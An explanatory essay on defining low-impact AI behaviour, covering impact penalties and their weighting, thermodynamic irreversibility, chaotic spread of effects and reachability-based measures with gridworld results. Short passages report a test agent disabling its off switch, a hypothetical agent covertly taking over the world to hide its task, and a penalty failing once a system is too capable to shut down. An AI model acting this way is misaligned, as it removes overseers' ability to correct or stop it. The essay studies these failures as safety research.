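# Defining low-impact action when effects cannot be undone and keep spreading

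## What a low-impact action is and how it would be measured

A low-impact agent is a hypothetical AI system that carries out one task and leaves the rest of the world roughly as it would otherwise have been. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The idea comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous when a very capable system pursues it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three such goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these in the expected way, but a powerful one could satisfy them as written by turning the Earth's resources over to paperclip production, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient to destroy the tumour.

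Two other examples recur in discussions of the subject. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, enchanted brooms multiply and keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. The goal "make sure the cauldron is full" gives them no reason to stop, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. In the second, someone asks a system to paint all cars pink, and it releases self-replicating machines that paint every car and then keep replicating. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron with a few trips to the well and paint the cars with ordinary paint.

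Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a list of prohibitions has to grow with the system's power. A ban on killing people must be followed by bans on imprisoning them and on making them less free or less happy. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which whoever describes an action must state both what it changes and everything it leaves alone. A general penalty on change avoids the need for a list. This approach is based on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves, so a big disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help.

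"Impact" may be easier to define than "harm". *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) observes that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it is a big event. It adds that a system that overestimates the impact of its actions loses some usefulness but does no damage. But in the pink cars example, owners noticing the new colour and the machines continuing to replicate are both consequences of the finished task. It is hard to explain why only the replication counts as a side effect without mentioning what people care about. Victoria Krakovna, one of the main researchers in the field, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is probably impossible to make a useful measure that ignores human values.

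The formal work began on web forums. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, asked readers for mathematical tools that could turn the intuition into a number, and Armstrong (2013), in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, worked through one design as a thought experiment. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, then published an article on low impact that gathered the known objections. The paper with Levinstein followed, and later authors usually date it to 2017, when it appeared as a preprint. From 2018 on, the proposals became concrete enough to program. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which penalises an agent for closing off states of the world it could otherwise have reached. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

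### The penalty and its weight

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

The function u scores the task, for example 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact on the world, and the factor μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how much the penalty counts against the task score. The agent chooses the plan it expects to give the highest U. The formula does not specify how to calculate R, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

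The task score u needs a ceiling. If every paperclip added a point without limit, and impact grew more slowly than the number of paperclips, then enough paperclips would outweigh any impact penalty. Armstrong's 2012 post therefore uses the example of a paperclip maker whose score rises up to a thousand paperclips and stays flat afterwards.

Capping u also limits the impact that the agent will accept. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing gives u = 0 and R = 0, so that U = 0. A plan beats doing nothing only if u − μR is above zero, which means that R is below u/μ and so below 1/μ. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* made this point for μ = 1, noting that an agent that can always do nothing will never accept an expected penalty above 1. R has no cap in this scheme, so a sufficiently drastic plan always loses to doing nothing.

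Armstrong and Levinstein also want it to be fairly easy to score close to the maximum, because this limits what a drastic plan can gain. Suppose one careful filling leaves the cauldron full with probability 0.99, and a legion of brooms raises this to 0.9999. The brooms add only 0.0099 to the expected value of u, so using them scores worse than the careful filling if it also adds more than 0.0099 to μR. If a modest plan earned only half of the possible score, a drastic plan could gain far more.

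The calculation relies on a weak assumption, that an idle agent has R = 0. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI was never turned on, and a running machine that does nothing still differs from a machine that is off. For example, people may know it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is active. The box's only purpose here is to make the two worlds more alike, whereas most proposals for boxing an AI aim to contain it.

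The designer still has to choose μ, and the natural way is to start with a very high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The agent might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. A made-up example with three plans and two candidate penalties shows how that can happen.

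| Plan | Task score u | R under penalty A | R under penalty B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.9 | 1 | 98 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Under penalty A, the agent chooses the modest plan for every μ between about 0.001 and 0.9, and almost any search will try a value in that range. Under penalty B, the agent never chooses the modest plan. It does nothing until μ drops to 0.01, then switches to the drastic plan just below that value, because the drastic plan has a higher task score per unit of penalty. In an intermediate case, where the modest plan had R = 88, the agent would choose it for μ between roughly 0.0083 and 0.0102, but a designer who lowered μ from 0.012 to 0.008 in one step would skip that range. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can happen with any fixed step size.

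Penalty B is close to saturation, where all available actions receive about the same maximal penalty, so the penalty no longer guides the choice. No value of μ fixes this. A hard limit on R might do slightly better. Lindner and colleagues note that μ can be read as the Lagrange multiplier for such a limit, and in the table a limit of 99 would pick out the modest plan even under penalty B. But the designer would have to know to set the limit between 98 and 100, which is no easier to find by trial.

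Even with a sensible-looking penalty, there may be no safe range, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the central failure of tuning. Once it is clear that the AI has done something, people report and comment on it, and the news may affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Every useful action then carries a large penalty R, so the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact.

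In his 2013 post, Armstrong hoped to separate three outcomes: the agent does nothing, it builds a paperclip and little else, or it optimises the universe. A commenter added a fourth, in which the agent builds its paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody finds out about the paperclip. A stronger penalty makes this cover-up less likely, but it also makes the agent less likely to build only the paperclip. Armstrong replied that the AI itself could tell a world with a takeover from a world without one, and would therefore count the difference. As the commenter answered, this helps only if the difference is large in R.

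Naiff and Goel raise another weakness of trial and error. The designer lowers μ while watching for trouble, but a capable agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer does not, so the system can leave the safe range without the designer seeing anything wrong.

### The parts of a definition

Suppose a household robot has to cross a room and a vase stands in its way. The robot lifts the vase, rolls past, and puts it back where it stood. Most people would call this low impact, so a good R should be close to zero for this plan and clearly higher for one in which the robot knocks the vase over and drives across the pieces.

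Researchers usually describe such a scene as a Markov decision process, a simplified model in which time passes in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, which records everything the model tracks, in this case the positions of the robot and the vase and whether the vase is whole. The robot picks an *action*, such as gripping or rolling forward. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and the action. A *policy* assigns an action to every state the robot might be in.

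The robot also collects rewards as it goes, and *discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of its full value. If the objective discounts penalties in the same way, later damage also counts for less.

The do-nothing action, which researchers write as ∅, matters more than the others in this literature. It could mean motors at rest for a robot, or an empty output for a program that produces text. Researchers use it to give "what would have happened anyway" a definite meaning inside the model.

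Naiff and Goel divide the problem of defining R into three.

- The *baseline* is the world with which one compares the result of an action. It could be the room before the robot moved, or the room as it would be now if the robot had chosen ∅ at every step.
- The *deviation measure* is the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number. It might count the objects that are out of place, or add up the distances by which they have moved.
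- The *world model* is the agent's own means of predicting what will follow from an action or from inaction. The robot needs it twice over, since it has to judge a plan before carrying it out, and it can never observe the room in which it stood still.

Lindner and colleagues divide the problem almost the same way. Their three design choices are the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale, which is μ in the earlier formula. They do not list the world model, which is easy to overlook because in a small simulated room the researcher can give the agent the true transition rule. In a real room nobody has that rule, and R is only as good as the agent's predictions. R can also change when the room does not, because a robot that learns more physics will predict more consequences of lifting the same vase. Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent could gain by distorting its own model until its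 plans appear harmless. In 2023 they found hardly any work on either problem in connection with low impact.

### What it would mean that nothing has changed

The robot has crossed the room and the vase is back in its place. Whether anything has changed depends first on the baseline. Compared with the room a minute ago, the patch of sunlight has moved and the flowers have taken up a little water, but the robot caused neither change. Comparing the room with how it would be now if the robot had stood still leaves only the robot's effects. The vase is half a millimetre further left, the water in it is still swirling, the gripper has warmed the glass, the wheels have disturbed the dust, and the robot's memory holds a record of the episode.

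R depends on how deviation is measured. If the measure counts every physical difference, the careful robot has changed everything it touched, and more care will not bring the number to zero. If it counts only whether an unbroken vase is in roughly the right place, the robot has changed nothing. The owner presumably means something like the second measure, but that would also give a zero to a robot that left a long scratch in the floor. Timing also matters, because a penalty applied at every step includes the seconds when the vase is in the air, while a penalty on the final state does not.

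The strict reading is unworkable for two physical reasons. Every action raises entropy somewhere, so no later action can restore the exact earlier state of the whole world. The differences an action makes also spread, at up to the speed of light, and may become large far from where they started. Armstrong and Levinstein have both facts in mind when they write that the repercussions of any action "percolate through the future light-cone, changing things subtly but irreversibly". A strict R would keep penalizing the robot for the vase long after the room was gone. It would penalize any other action about as much, including breaking the vase, which would make it very similar to penalty B.

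## Why physical actions cannot be fully undone, and how fast their effects spread

The robot cannot remove every trace of having moved the vase because of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Chaos theory explains how a difference too small to measure can later determine where a storm forms.

### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

A room's *microstate* is the exact position and velocity of every particle in it, which nobody can know. People instead use a coarser description, called a *macrostate*, such as the room's temperature, its air pressure and where the furniture stands. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* illustrates the difference with checkers on a board, where the microstate is the list of every piece's coordinates and the macrostate is the overall pattern, such as a star or a clump.

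Entropy measures how many microstates share a macrostate. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula

S = k ln W

The entropy of a system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements consistent with its large-scale state and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules. Only one arrangement puts them all in the left half, but about 10^29 arrangements put fifty in each half. Gas that starts on the left and moves about at random will almost certainly spread out, because nearly all the possible arrangements are spread out. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this: the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls.

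Entropy can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a macrostate has an entropy of n bits, someone who knows only the macrostate needs n more answers to identify the microstate. Each doubling of W adds one bit, so one bit equals k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses this conversion.

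### How reversible laws produce irreversible events

The laws that govern particles do not single out a direction of time. If someone filmed colliding molecules and played the film backwards, every collision would still obey those laws. (The exact symmetry also swaps particles for antiparticles and left for right, which makes no difference here.) The same is true of a film of a shattering vase, although nobody has seen shards draw heat from the floor and jump back together.

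Physicists represent a microstate as a single point in *phase space*, which has six dimensions for each particle, three for its position and three for its momentum. Someone who knows the microstate only roughly can mark out a region that must contain the point. By Liouville's theorem, this region moves and changes shape over time, but its volume stays the same. Two different microstates never merge, so the present always contains enough information to reconstruct the past. An observer who could track every particle would therefore see no increase in entropy.

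Only the region's shape changes. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) uses a simple model called the baker's map, named after the way a baker works dough. The map takes a square, stretches it to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on the left. If all the possible states start in the left half of the square, one step turns this region into the bottom half. The next step turns it into two horizontal stripes, each a quarter of the square high, and the next into four thinner ones. After ten steps there are 512 stripes, each 1/1024 of the square high. They still cover half the area, but an observer who can't see details smaller than a hundredth of the square sees an even grey. This observer has to assume that the state could be anywhere in the square, so for them the entropy has risen by one bit.

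Mixing alone does not explain why entropy rises towards the future. If the baker's map runs backwards from the same starting region, it produces vertical stripes, and the blurred picture turns grey just as quickly. Most physicists and philosophers explain the difference between past and future by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (Ismael, 2023) gives the example of a cup of coffee with half-mixed cream. From the present state and the time-symmetric laws alone, one would conclude that the cream was *more* mixed a minute ago, as it will be a minute from now. Only the assumption of a low-entropy past makes it reasonable to infer that someone has just poured the cream in.

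Ismael uses the same reasoning to explain why actions affect the future but not the past. Someone who walks across a beach leaves footprints, which remain as records until the tide washes them away. On her account, an action's effects are its future records. This asymmetry appears only in the macroscopic description, because in a strictly deterministic world a robot could act differently now only if yesterday's microstate had also been slightly different.

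The second law is not in doubt for anything the size of a vase, but it is not fully settled how far this explanation carries over from models to real matter. Ebtekar and Hutter point to simple systems in which one can prove that exactly reversible microscopic dynamics are compatible with irreversible behaviour at the coarse level. They say it is still an open problem to characterise which coarse descriptions of a real system behave this way, even approximately.

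### The vase in numbers

Suppose the vase weighs 1 kg and the robot lifts it by 1 m. This takes 1 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 1 m = 9.8 joules, which the raised vase holds as potential energy. When the vase is lowered, the gears and motor of an ordinary robot turn this energy into heat, which then leaks into the room. The vase is back at its old height, but the battery holds at least 9.8 joules less and the room holds 9.8 joules more heat.

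Heat Q that enters surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. At 293 kelvin (20 °C), 9.8 joules of heat raise it by 9.8/293 ≈ 0.033 joules per kelvin. The formula holds when the temperature hardly changes, and 9.8 joules warm the air of a 50-cubic-metre room by less than 0.0002 degrees.

Dividing by 9.57 × 10^-24 converts the result to about 3.5 × 10^21 bits, enough to fill about 440 million one-terabyte drives. This means that the number of microstates consistent with everything anyone could measure about the room has doubled 3.5 × 10^21 times. The probability that the heat will spontaneously concentrate again and return the energy is roughly 1 in 2^(3.5 × 10^21).

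Better engineering makes this figure smaller. A motor that recovers 60 per cent of the energy on the way down still leaves 3.9 joules of heat, which amounts to 1.4 × 10^21 bits of entropy. Only a frictionless robot that moved infinitely slowly would create no entropy, and it could never complete a movement.

The robot could try to tidy up the heat as well. Daniel C, in an Alignment Forum post that grew out of work with Ebtekar, lists three ways in which an agent can lower the entropy of one part of the world:

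- It can push waste heat into the surroundings, as an air conditioner does.
- It can measure the part and use the result to put it in order, which fills the agent's memory with a record of the former disorder.
- It can use information about the part that it already has.

None of these lowers the total entropy. The last one creates no new entropy, but to apply it to the vase, the robot would already need roughly 3.5 × 10^21 bits of information about how the molecules in the room are moving.

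Now suppose the robot lifts the vase and lets go. The vase smashes, and almost all of the same 9.8 joules still end up as heat, with a little left in the new glass surfaces. The arrangement of the shards also adds some entropy. If there are a thousand shards, and it takes six numbers of 20 bits each to describe how one lies, they add 120,000 bits, which is negligible compared with the 3.5 × 10^21 bits from the heat. Smashing the vase therefore creates practically the same amount of entropy as putting it back carefully. A penalty on total entropy would hardly distinguish between the two, even though the owner cares only about whether the vase is broken.

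### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Arguments about low impact easily go wrong because the word "irreversible" has at least three meanings.

- *Microscopic* irreversibility would mean that the laws forbid the reverse process, or that the present state does not determine the past. In classical physics nothing is irreversible in this sense, including a smashed vase.
- *Thermodynamic* irreversibility means that total entropy has risen, so nobody can undo the process without raising entropy elsewhere. Every real action is irreversible in this sense, including the careful lift.
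- *Practical* irreversibility means that nobody can return to a similar enough state at an acceptable cost. The careful lift is reversible in this sense. A smashed vase is reversible if it came from a shop that has more of them, and irreversible if it was an heirloom.

A rule against irreversible actions has to use the practical meaning of "irreversible", because the rule would forbid nothing under the microscopic meaning and everything under the thermodynamic one. But the practical meaning depends on what counts as similar enough, how many resources a repair takes and what tools are available, and physics does not determine any of these.

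Even if microscopic reversibility holds, meaning the laws of physics run equally well in both directions, a sufficiently advanced agent could not make events replay backwards just by reversing the velocity of every molecule in the room. This would need extreme precision, and some of what the agent would have to reverse has already left the room.

### How far an effect can have travelled

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. An event's *future light cone* is the set of places and times that a signal from the event can reach. One second after the robot grips the vase, all effects of the grip lie within about 300,000 kilometres of it. The Moon is further away than that, so the grip cannot affect it for about 1.3 seconds.

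In 2012, while looking for a measure of impact, Armstrong used a plant in his back garden as an example. The plant interacts with the particles around it, and he wrote that if it had been of another species, the atoms in the Sun would have been in different positions within eight minutes. Light and changes in gravity both take eight minutes to travel the 150 million kilometres to the Sun.

The figure is the time of *first arrival*, and the influence that arrives is tiny. A one-kilogram plant pulls an atom in the Sun towards it with an acceleration of about 3 × 10^-33 m/s². If nothing else acted on the atom, this would move it in a day by about a hundred-millionth of the width of a proton. The difference in pull between one species and another is smaller still. The influence becomes *visible*, meaning that someone could notice events have taken a different course, only much later. How much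 later depends on what amplifies it. An impact measure that checks exact positions therefore registers a change at first arrival, long before a human observer could notice one.

The light cone also strictly limits what an agent can undo. A warm room gives off infrared radiation, which can pass through a window or heat the outside wall, and some of this energy escapes into space. An agent that decides one second later to restore the old microstate would have to catch radiation that is already up to 300,000 kilometres away. Nothing sent after the radiation can overtake it, because it travels at the speed of light, though a mirror set up in advance could have sent it back.

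### Chaos among molecules

The amplifier is *chaos*, the rapid growth of tiny differences in starting conditions into large differences later. In the simplest kind, a difference doubles in every period of length T, so that

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/T)

where δ₀ is the difference at the start. A thousandfold smaller start delays any given outcome by only ten doublings. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) takes pinball as an example. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, no player can plan the next shot, and neither can a machine of any intelligence.

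Collisions between gas molecules amplify small changes far more than a pinball table does. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel asked what would happen to a gas on Earth if someone moved one gram of matter by one centimetre on Sirius, a star 8.6 light years away. By modern figures, gravity on Earth would change by about 2.5 × 10^-66 m/s² when the effect arrived 8.6 years later. An air molecule flies for about 1.4 × 10^-10 seconds between collisions, and in that time the change tilts its path by roughly 10^-78 radians. But the molecule travels about 200 times its own diameter on each flight, so it strikes the next molecule slightly off the original spot and rebounds with an error about 200 times as large. Since 200^34 is about 10^78, the molecule is flying in a completely different direction after about 34 collisions, or five nanoseconds. It then misses molecules that it would have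 hit, and their paths change too.

In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would significantly change a gas molecule's path after a little over fifty collisions with other molecules.

These estimates treat molecules as classical billiard balls. In quantum mechanics, no molecule has a path defined nearly that precisely, and the uncertainty in its motion makes its direction unpredictable after a few collisions anyway. The gram on Sirius is therefore better understood as a measure of how strongly collisions amplify a difference than as a real cause. If the robot moves a vase by a metre, the change in the vase's gravity alone would scramble the classical paths of air molecules a few metres away within about ten collisions. The robot's arm also pushes directly on more than 10^23 air molecules.

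### When a difference becomes visible: the weather

No one cares which direction a molecule moves. The usual test case for visible effects is the weather, where researchers have measured how differences grow.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated from there. Later estimates are somewhat longer. In one, cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would allow useful forecasts for the middle latitudes out to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to include individual storm clouds, the differences between two nearly identical atmospheres stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in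 the tropics.

Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, and Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. If the doubling time were fixed, measuring more precisely could extend a forecast by any number of days. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that an error takes a week to spread from the scale of large storms to the whole map, half a week to reach that scale from the one below, a quarter of a week for the step before that, and so on. The total never exceeds two weeks, however small the scale on which the error began. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. If Lorenz was right, an agent gains almost nothing by moving more gently, because a disturbance a million times weaker changes the weather at nearly the same date.

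Research with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. These neural networks learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, and they now match or beat the best physics-based models over the usual forecast range. Vonich and Hakim used the weather that actually followed to find the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts from one such model, GraphCast. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some detectable skill remained at 33 days. They suggest that fast error growth at small scales may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

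Their own checks weaken that reading. In a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improved starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21 per cent, at day four. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Some of the "better" starting conditions were evidently compensating for GraphCast's own errors, so 30 days is not a measurement of the atmosphere's predictability limit. Nor could any forecaster have found these starting conditions at the time.

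*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with using these models to study chaos: when given smaller and smaller initial disturbances, AI weather models did not produce the accelerating growth seen in physics-based models. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. To test this explanation, the researchers trained 12 identical networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying only how much of the system the training data included. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on the full system showed very fast error growth, and their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

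The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version that forecasts in one-day steps stays skilful for 9.3 days. In the version that uses one-hour steps, small differences grow more like they would in a butterfly effect, and the forecast loses its skill after 2.0 days. The hourly version has to take 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the toy atmosphere.

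In the same study, a network trained to run the weather backwards estimated past weather with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts of the future. Such backward prediction should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because running friction and heat flow in reverse makes small errors grow very fast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarse data describe a smoother system that is less irreversible than the real one.

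*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is limited because all the runs started on the same day in June 2021. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the models also began with the maximum possible spread, so only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, could have shown fast growth there, and it did not. An agent that used such a model as its world model could forecast next week's weather very well and still badly underestimate how soon its own small disturbances would matter.

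Even if Vonich and Hakim are right about weak coupling, this only postpones the effect. GraphCast is chaotic, and in their tests small differences between two runs doubled about once a day. If a thousandth of a joule from the robot's movement stirs the air, the disturbance has about 10^-24 of the energy of the atmosphere's winds, which is roughly 10^21 joules, and so about 10^-12 of their speed. At one doubling a day, it takes 40 days to match the speed of those winds. This estimate is rough because friction damps the draught at first, but each thousandfold reduction in the draught's speed adds only ten days. On either view the robot's movement changes the weather within a few months, and on Lorenz's view within about three weeks. The climate stays the same, but rain falls on different days and storms take different paths.

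### Everything within reach

Doing nothing also has effects that spread and cannot be fully undone. A robot that stands still with its electronics on might draw five watts, all of which turns into heat. In two seconds it gives off as much heat as it would by lifting and lowering the vase, and in a minute about thirty times as much. It also blocks draughts, radiates and exerts gravity. The world's particles move differently if the robot chooses ∅ than if it lifts the vase, but every option affects them.

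Arbital's *Low impact* describes how a penalty on the number of things an AI affects could fail as the AI learns more about cause and effect. Early on, the AI may have a simple model in which most actions affect only a few things, and the penalty works as intended. Later it may adopt a more accurate model, in which each possible action influences every quark in its future light cone. The penalty is then the same for every action, so it no longer favors low-impact ones. A system that was safe in training would therefore become unsafe in use, possibly when it was already too intelligent for anyone to shut down. The later model is correct that, at the level of particles, every action, including doing nothing, changes everything it can reach.

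## Judging impact by whether earlier states can still be reached

Under the simplest definition, practical reversibility, an action has low impact if the agent could still return to a state similar enough to an earlier one. Several methods for training robots by trial and error already used this rule when *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examined it as an impact measure. In those methods, the agent learns a second policy that resets the scene after each attempt, and it avoids actions that would make the reset fail.

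### Unreachability

The *reachability* of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum means that the agent tries as well as it possibly can. If it is already at y, then N = 0 and R = 1. If it can never get there, R = 0. The *unreachability* penalty is

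d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline, for now the room before the robot moved. (The letter R with two states in brackets always means reachability. The penalty, which Armstrong and Levinstein call R, is d in this notation.)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot has moved the vase but could put it back in ten steps. Then R = 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, and the penalty is about 0.10. If returning the vase would take a hundred steps, the penalty is about 0.63. If the vase is broken and nobody can replace it, R is 0 and the penalty is 1. If it is broken but there is a 50 per cent chance of finding an identical one two hundred steps away, R = 0.5 × 0.99^200 ≈ 0.07 and the penalty is about 0.93. With γ = 1, time no longer matters and R is the probability of ever getting back to the earlier state, so moving the vase carries no penalty.

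The robot gets the low penalty for moving the vase even if it never puts the vase back, because R describes what the agent *could* do. R also depends on the agent's skill, so a machine that could rebuild a house in an afternoon would get a small penalty for demolishing one, if the rebuilt house counts as the same state.

### The same penalty for microstates

Whether a rebuilt house or a returned vase counts as the same state depends on what a "state" is. A small example shows how much. A room has three macrostates: the vase stands in its place, stands to one side, or lies in pieces. In one step the robot can do nothing, carry the vase from one place to the other, or smash it. Each macrostate contains a million microstates. At every step, the jostling of the molecules puts the room into a random one of the million microstates that belong to its current macrostate. With γ = 0.99, the penalties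 after the robot's first action are:

| First action | Penalty if states are macrostates | Penalty if states are microstates |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Move the vase aside | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| Smash the vase | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the robot has to return the room to its exact starting microstate. Its best strategy is to put the vase in its place and wait for the molecules to return to their original arrangement. The chance of that is one in a million at each step, and because of the discount, a recovery after more than a few hundred steps adds almost nothing to R, so R is only about 0.0001.

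This is saturation, and it happens even if the agent does nothing. Since only the differences between plans affect the agent's choice, a designer working with a million microstates could recover the gap between moving the vase and smashing it by multiplying the penalty weight μ by 10,000. In a real room, though, the heat from lifting the vase once multiplies the number of microstates by 2^(3.5 × 10^21), so the factor would need about 10^21 digits, and the agent's predictions would have to be equally precise.

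Dropping the discount also helps in the toy room, but only because the room is sealed. With γ = 1, moving the vase has a penalty of 0 because the original microstate eventually recurs, after about a million steps on average. This would not happen in a real room, because some of the heat escapes for good.

Using macrostates does not prevent saturation if the description includes anything that changes in only one direction. A clock reading is enough, because no later state shows the earlier time. A battery level or the robot's own log can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues observed saturation in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stays at 1, and the agent acts much as it would with no penalty. A baseline that moves with time removes this cause of saturation.

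### After the first broken egg

Even with a good description of states, unreachability has a second flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues call magnitude insensitivity. Suppose a robot has to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid it from breaking an egg, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. But the first broken egg already puts the starting state out of reach and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1. If the robot then smashes every vase in the kitchen, the penalty is still 1. Krakovna (2018), in a plain-language account of the work in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect", after the dieter who eats one biscuit and then finishes the packet.

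The flaw also appears in a test called the Box environment, where an agent on a small grid must move a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box, so the agent and the box can never both return to their starting positions. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

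### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues repair this by considering every state instead of only the baseline. For each state x, they ask how much harder it has become to reach x than it would be from the baseline, and they average the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. This measure is called *relative reachability*. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. Because it applies to each state separately, newly reachable states cannot make up for lost ones. This distinguishes relative reachability from penalties on *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that destroyed a vase and gained another option of equal size could have the same empowerment as before, but relative reachability would still count the loss of every state with an intact vase.

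A kitchen with one egg and two vases, each either whole or broken, has eight states if we ignore everything else. With γ = 1 and nothing broken, the robot can reach all of them.

| Broken so far | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The egg | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The egg and one vase | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

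After breaking the egg for the omelette, the robot still has a reason to spare the vases, but that reason weakens with every loss because each broken object halves the number of reachable states. A vase that breaks first adds 0.5 to the penalty, while one that breaks after the recipe's ten eggs adds only about 0.0005. So a milder form of the "what the hell effect" remains whenever a task requires many irreversible steps. The formula also treats an egg and an heirloom vase alike, since each accounts for half of the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people want to keep within reach, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This could solve both problems, but it brings human values back into a measure that was meant to work without them.

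### How the measures did in tests

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each gridworld and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. In the Box environment, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline they tried, the same as having no penalty. Relative reachability and Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure both scored close to 1 with every baseline.

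For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function the agent never saw. Even with this generous tuning, none of these weights made the unreachability penalty work, so its failure is quite convincing. Relative reachability did succeed, which shows that a good weight exists, but a designer without the hidden score might not be able to find it safely.

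Another test gave the agent a way to disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. The agent disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses of reachability and the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. An agent that stays on can still reach every state that a switched-off agent could, so there was no loss to penalise. Penalising gains in reachability as well prevented this, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it would also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

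### A list of all states

Relative reachability requires a list of all states and a way to compute the reachability R between any two of them. A room with 30 objects, each either in place or not, has about a billion states and a billion billion ordered pairs. In the gridworld experiments, the agent built a table of these values from experience. It started by treating all states as unreachable from one another, then updated the shortest paths it knew after each move. This method assumes that actions have predictable results, and it cannot detect the loss of a state the agent has never encountered. The agent also had a perfect simulator for working out what would have happened if it had done nothing.

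Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, so they propose averaging over a set of representative states. The choice of that set would largely determine what counts as impact.

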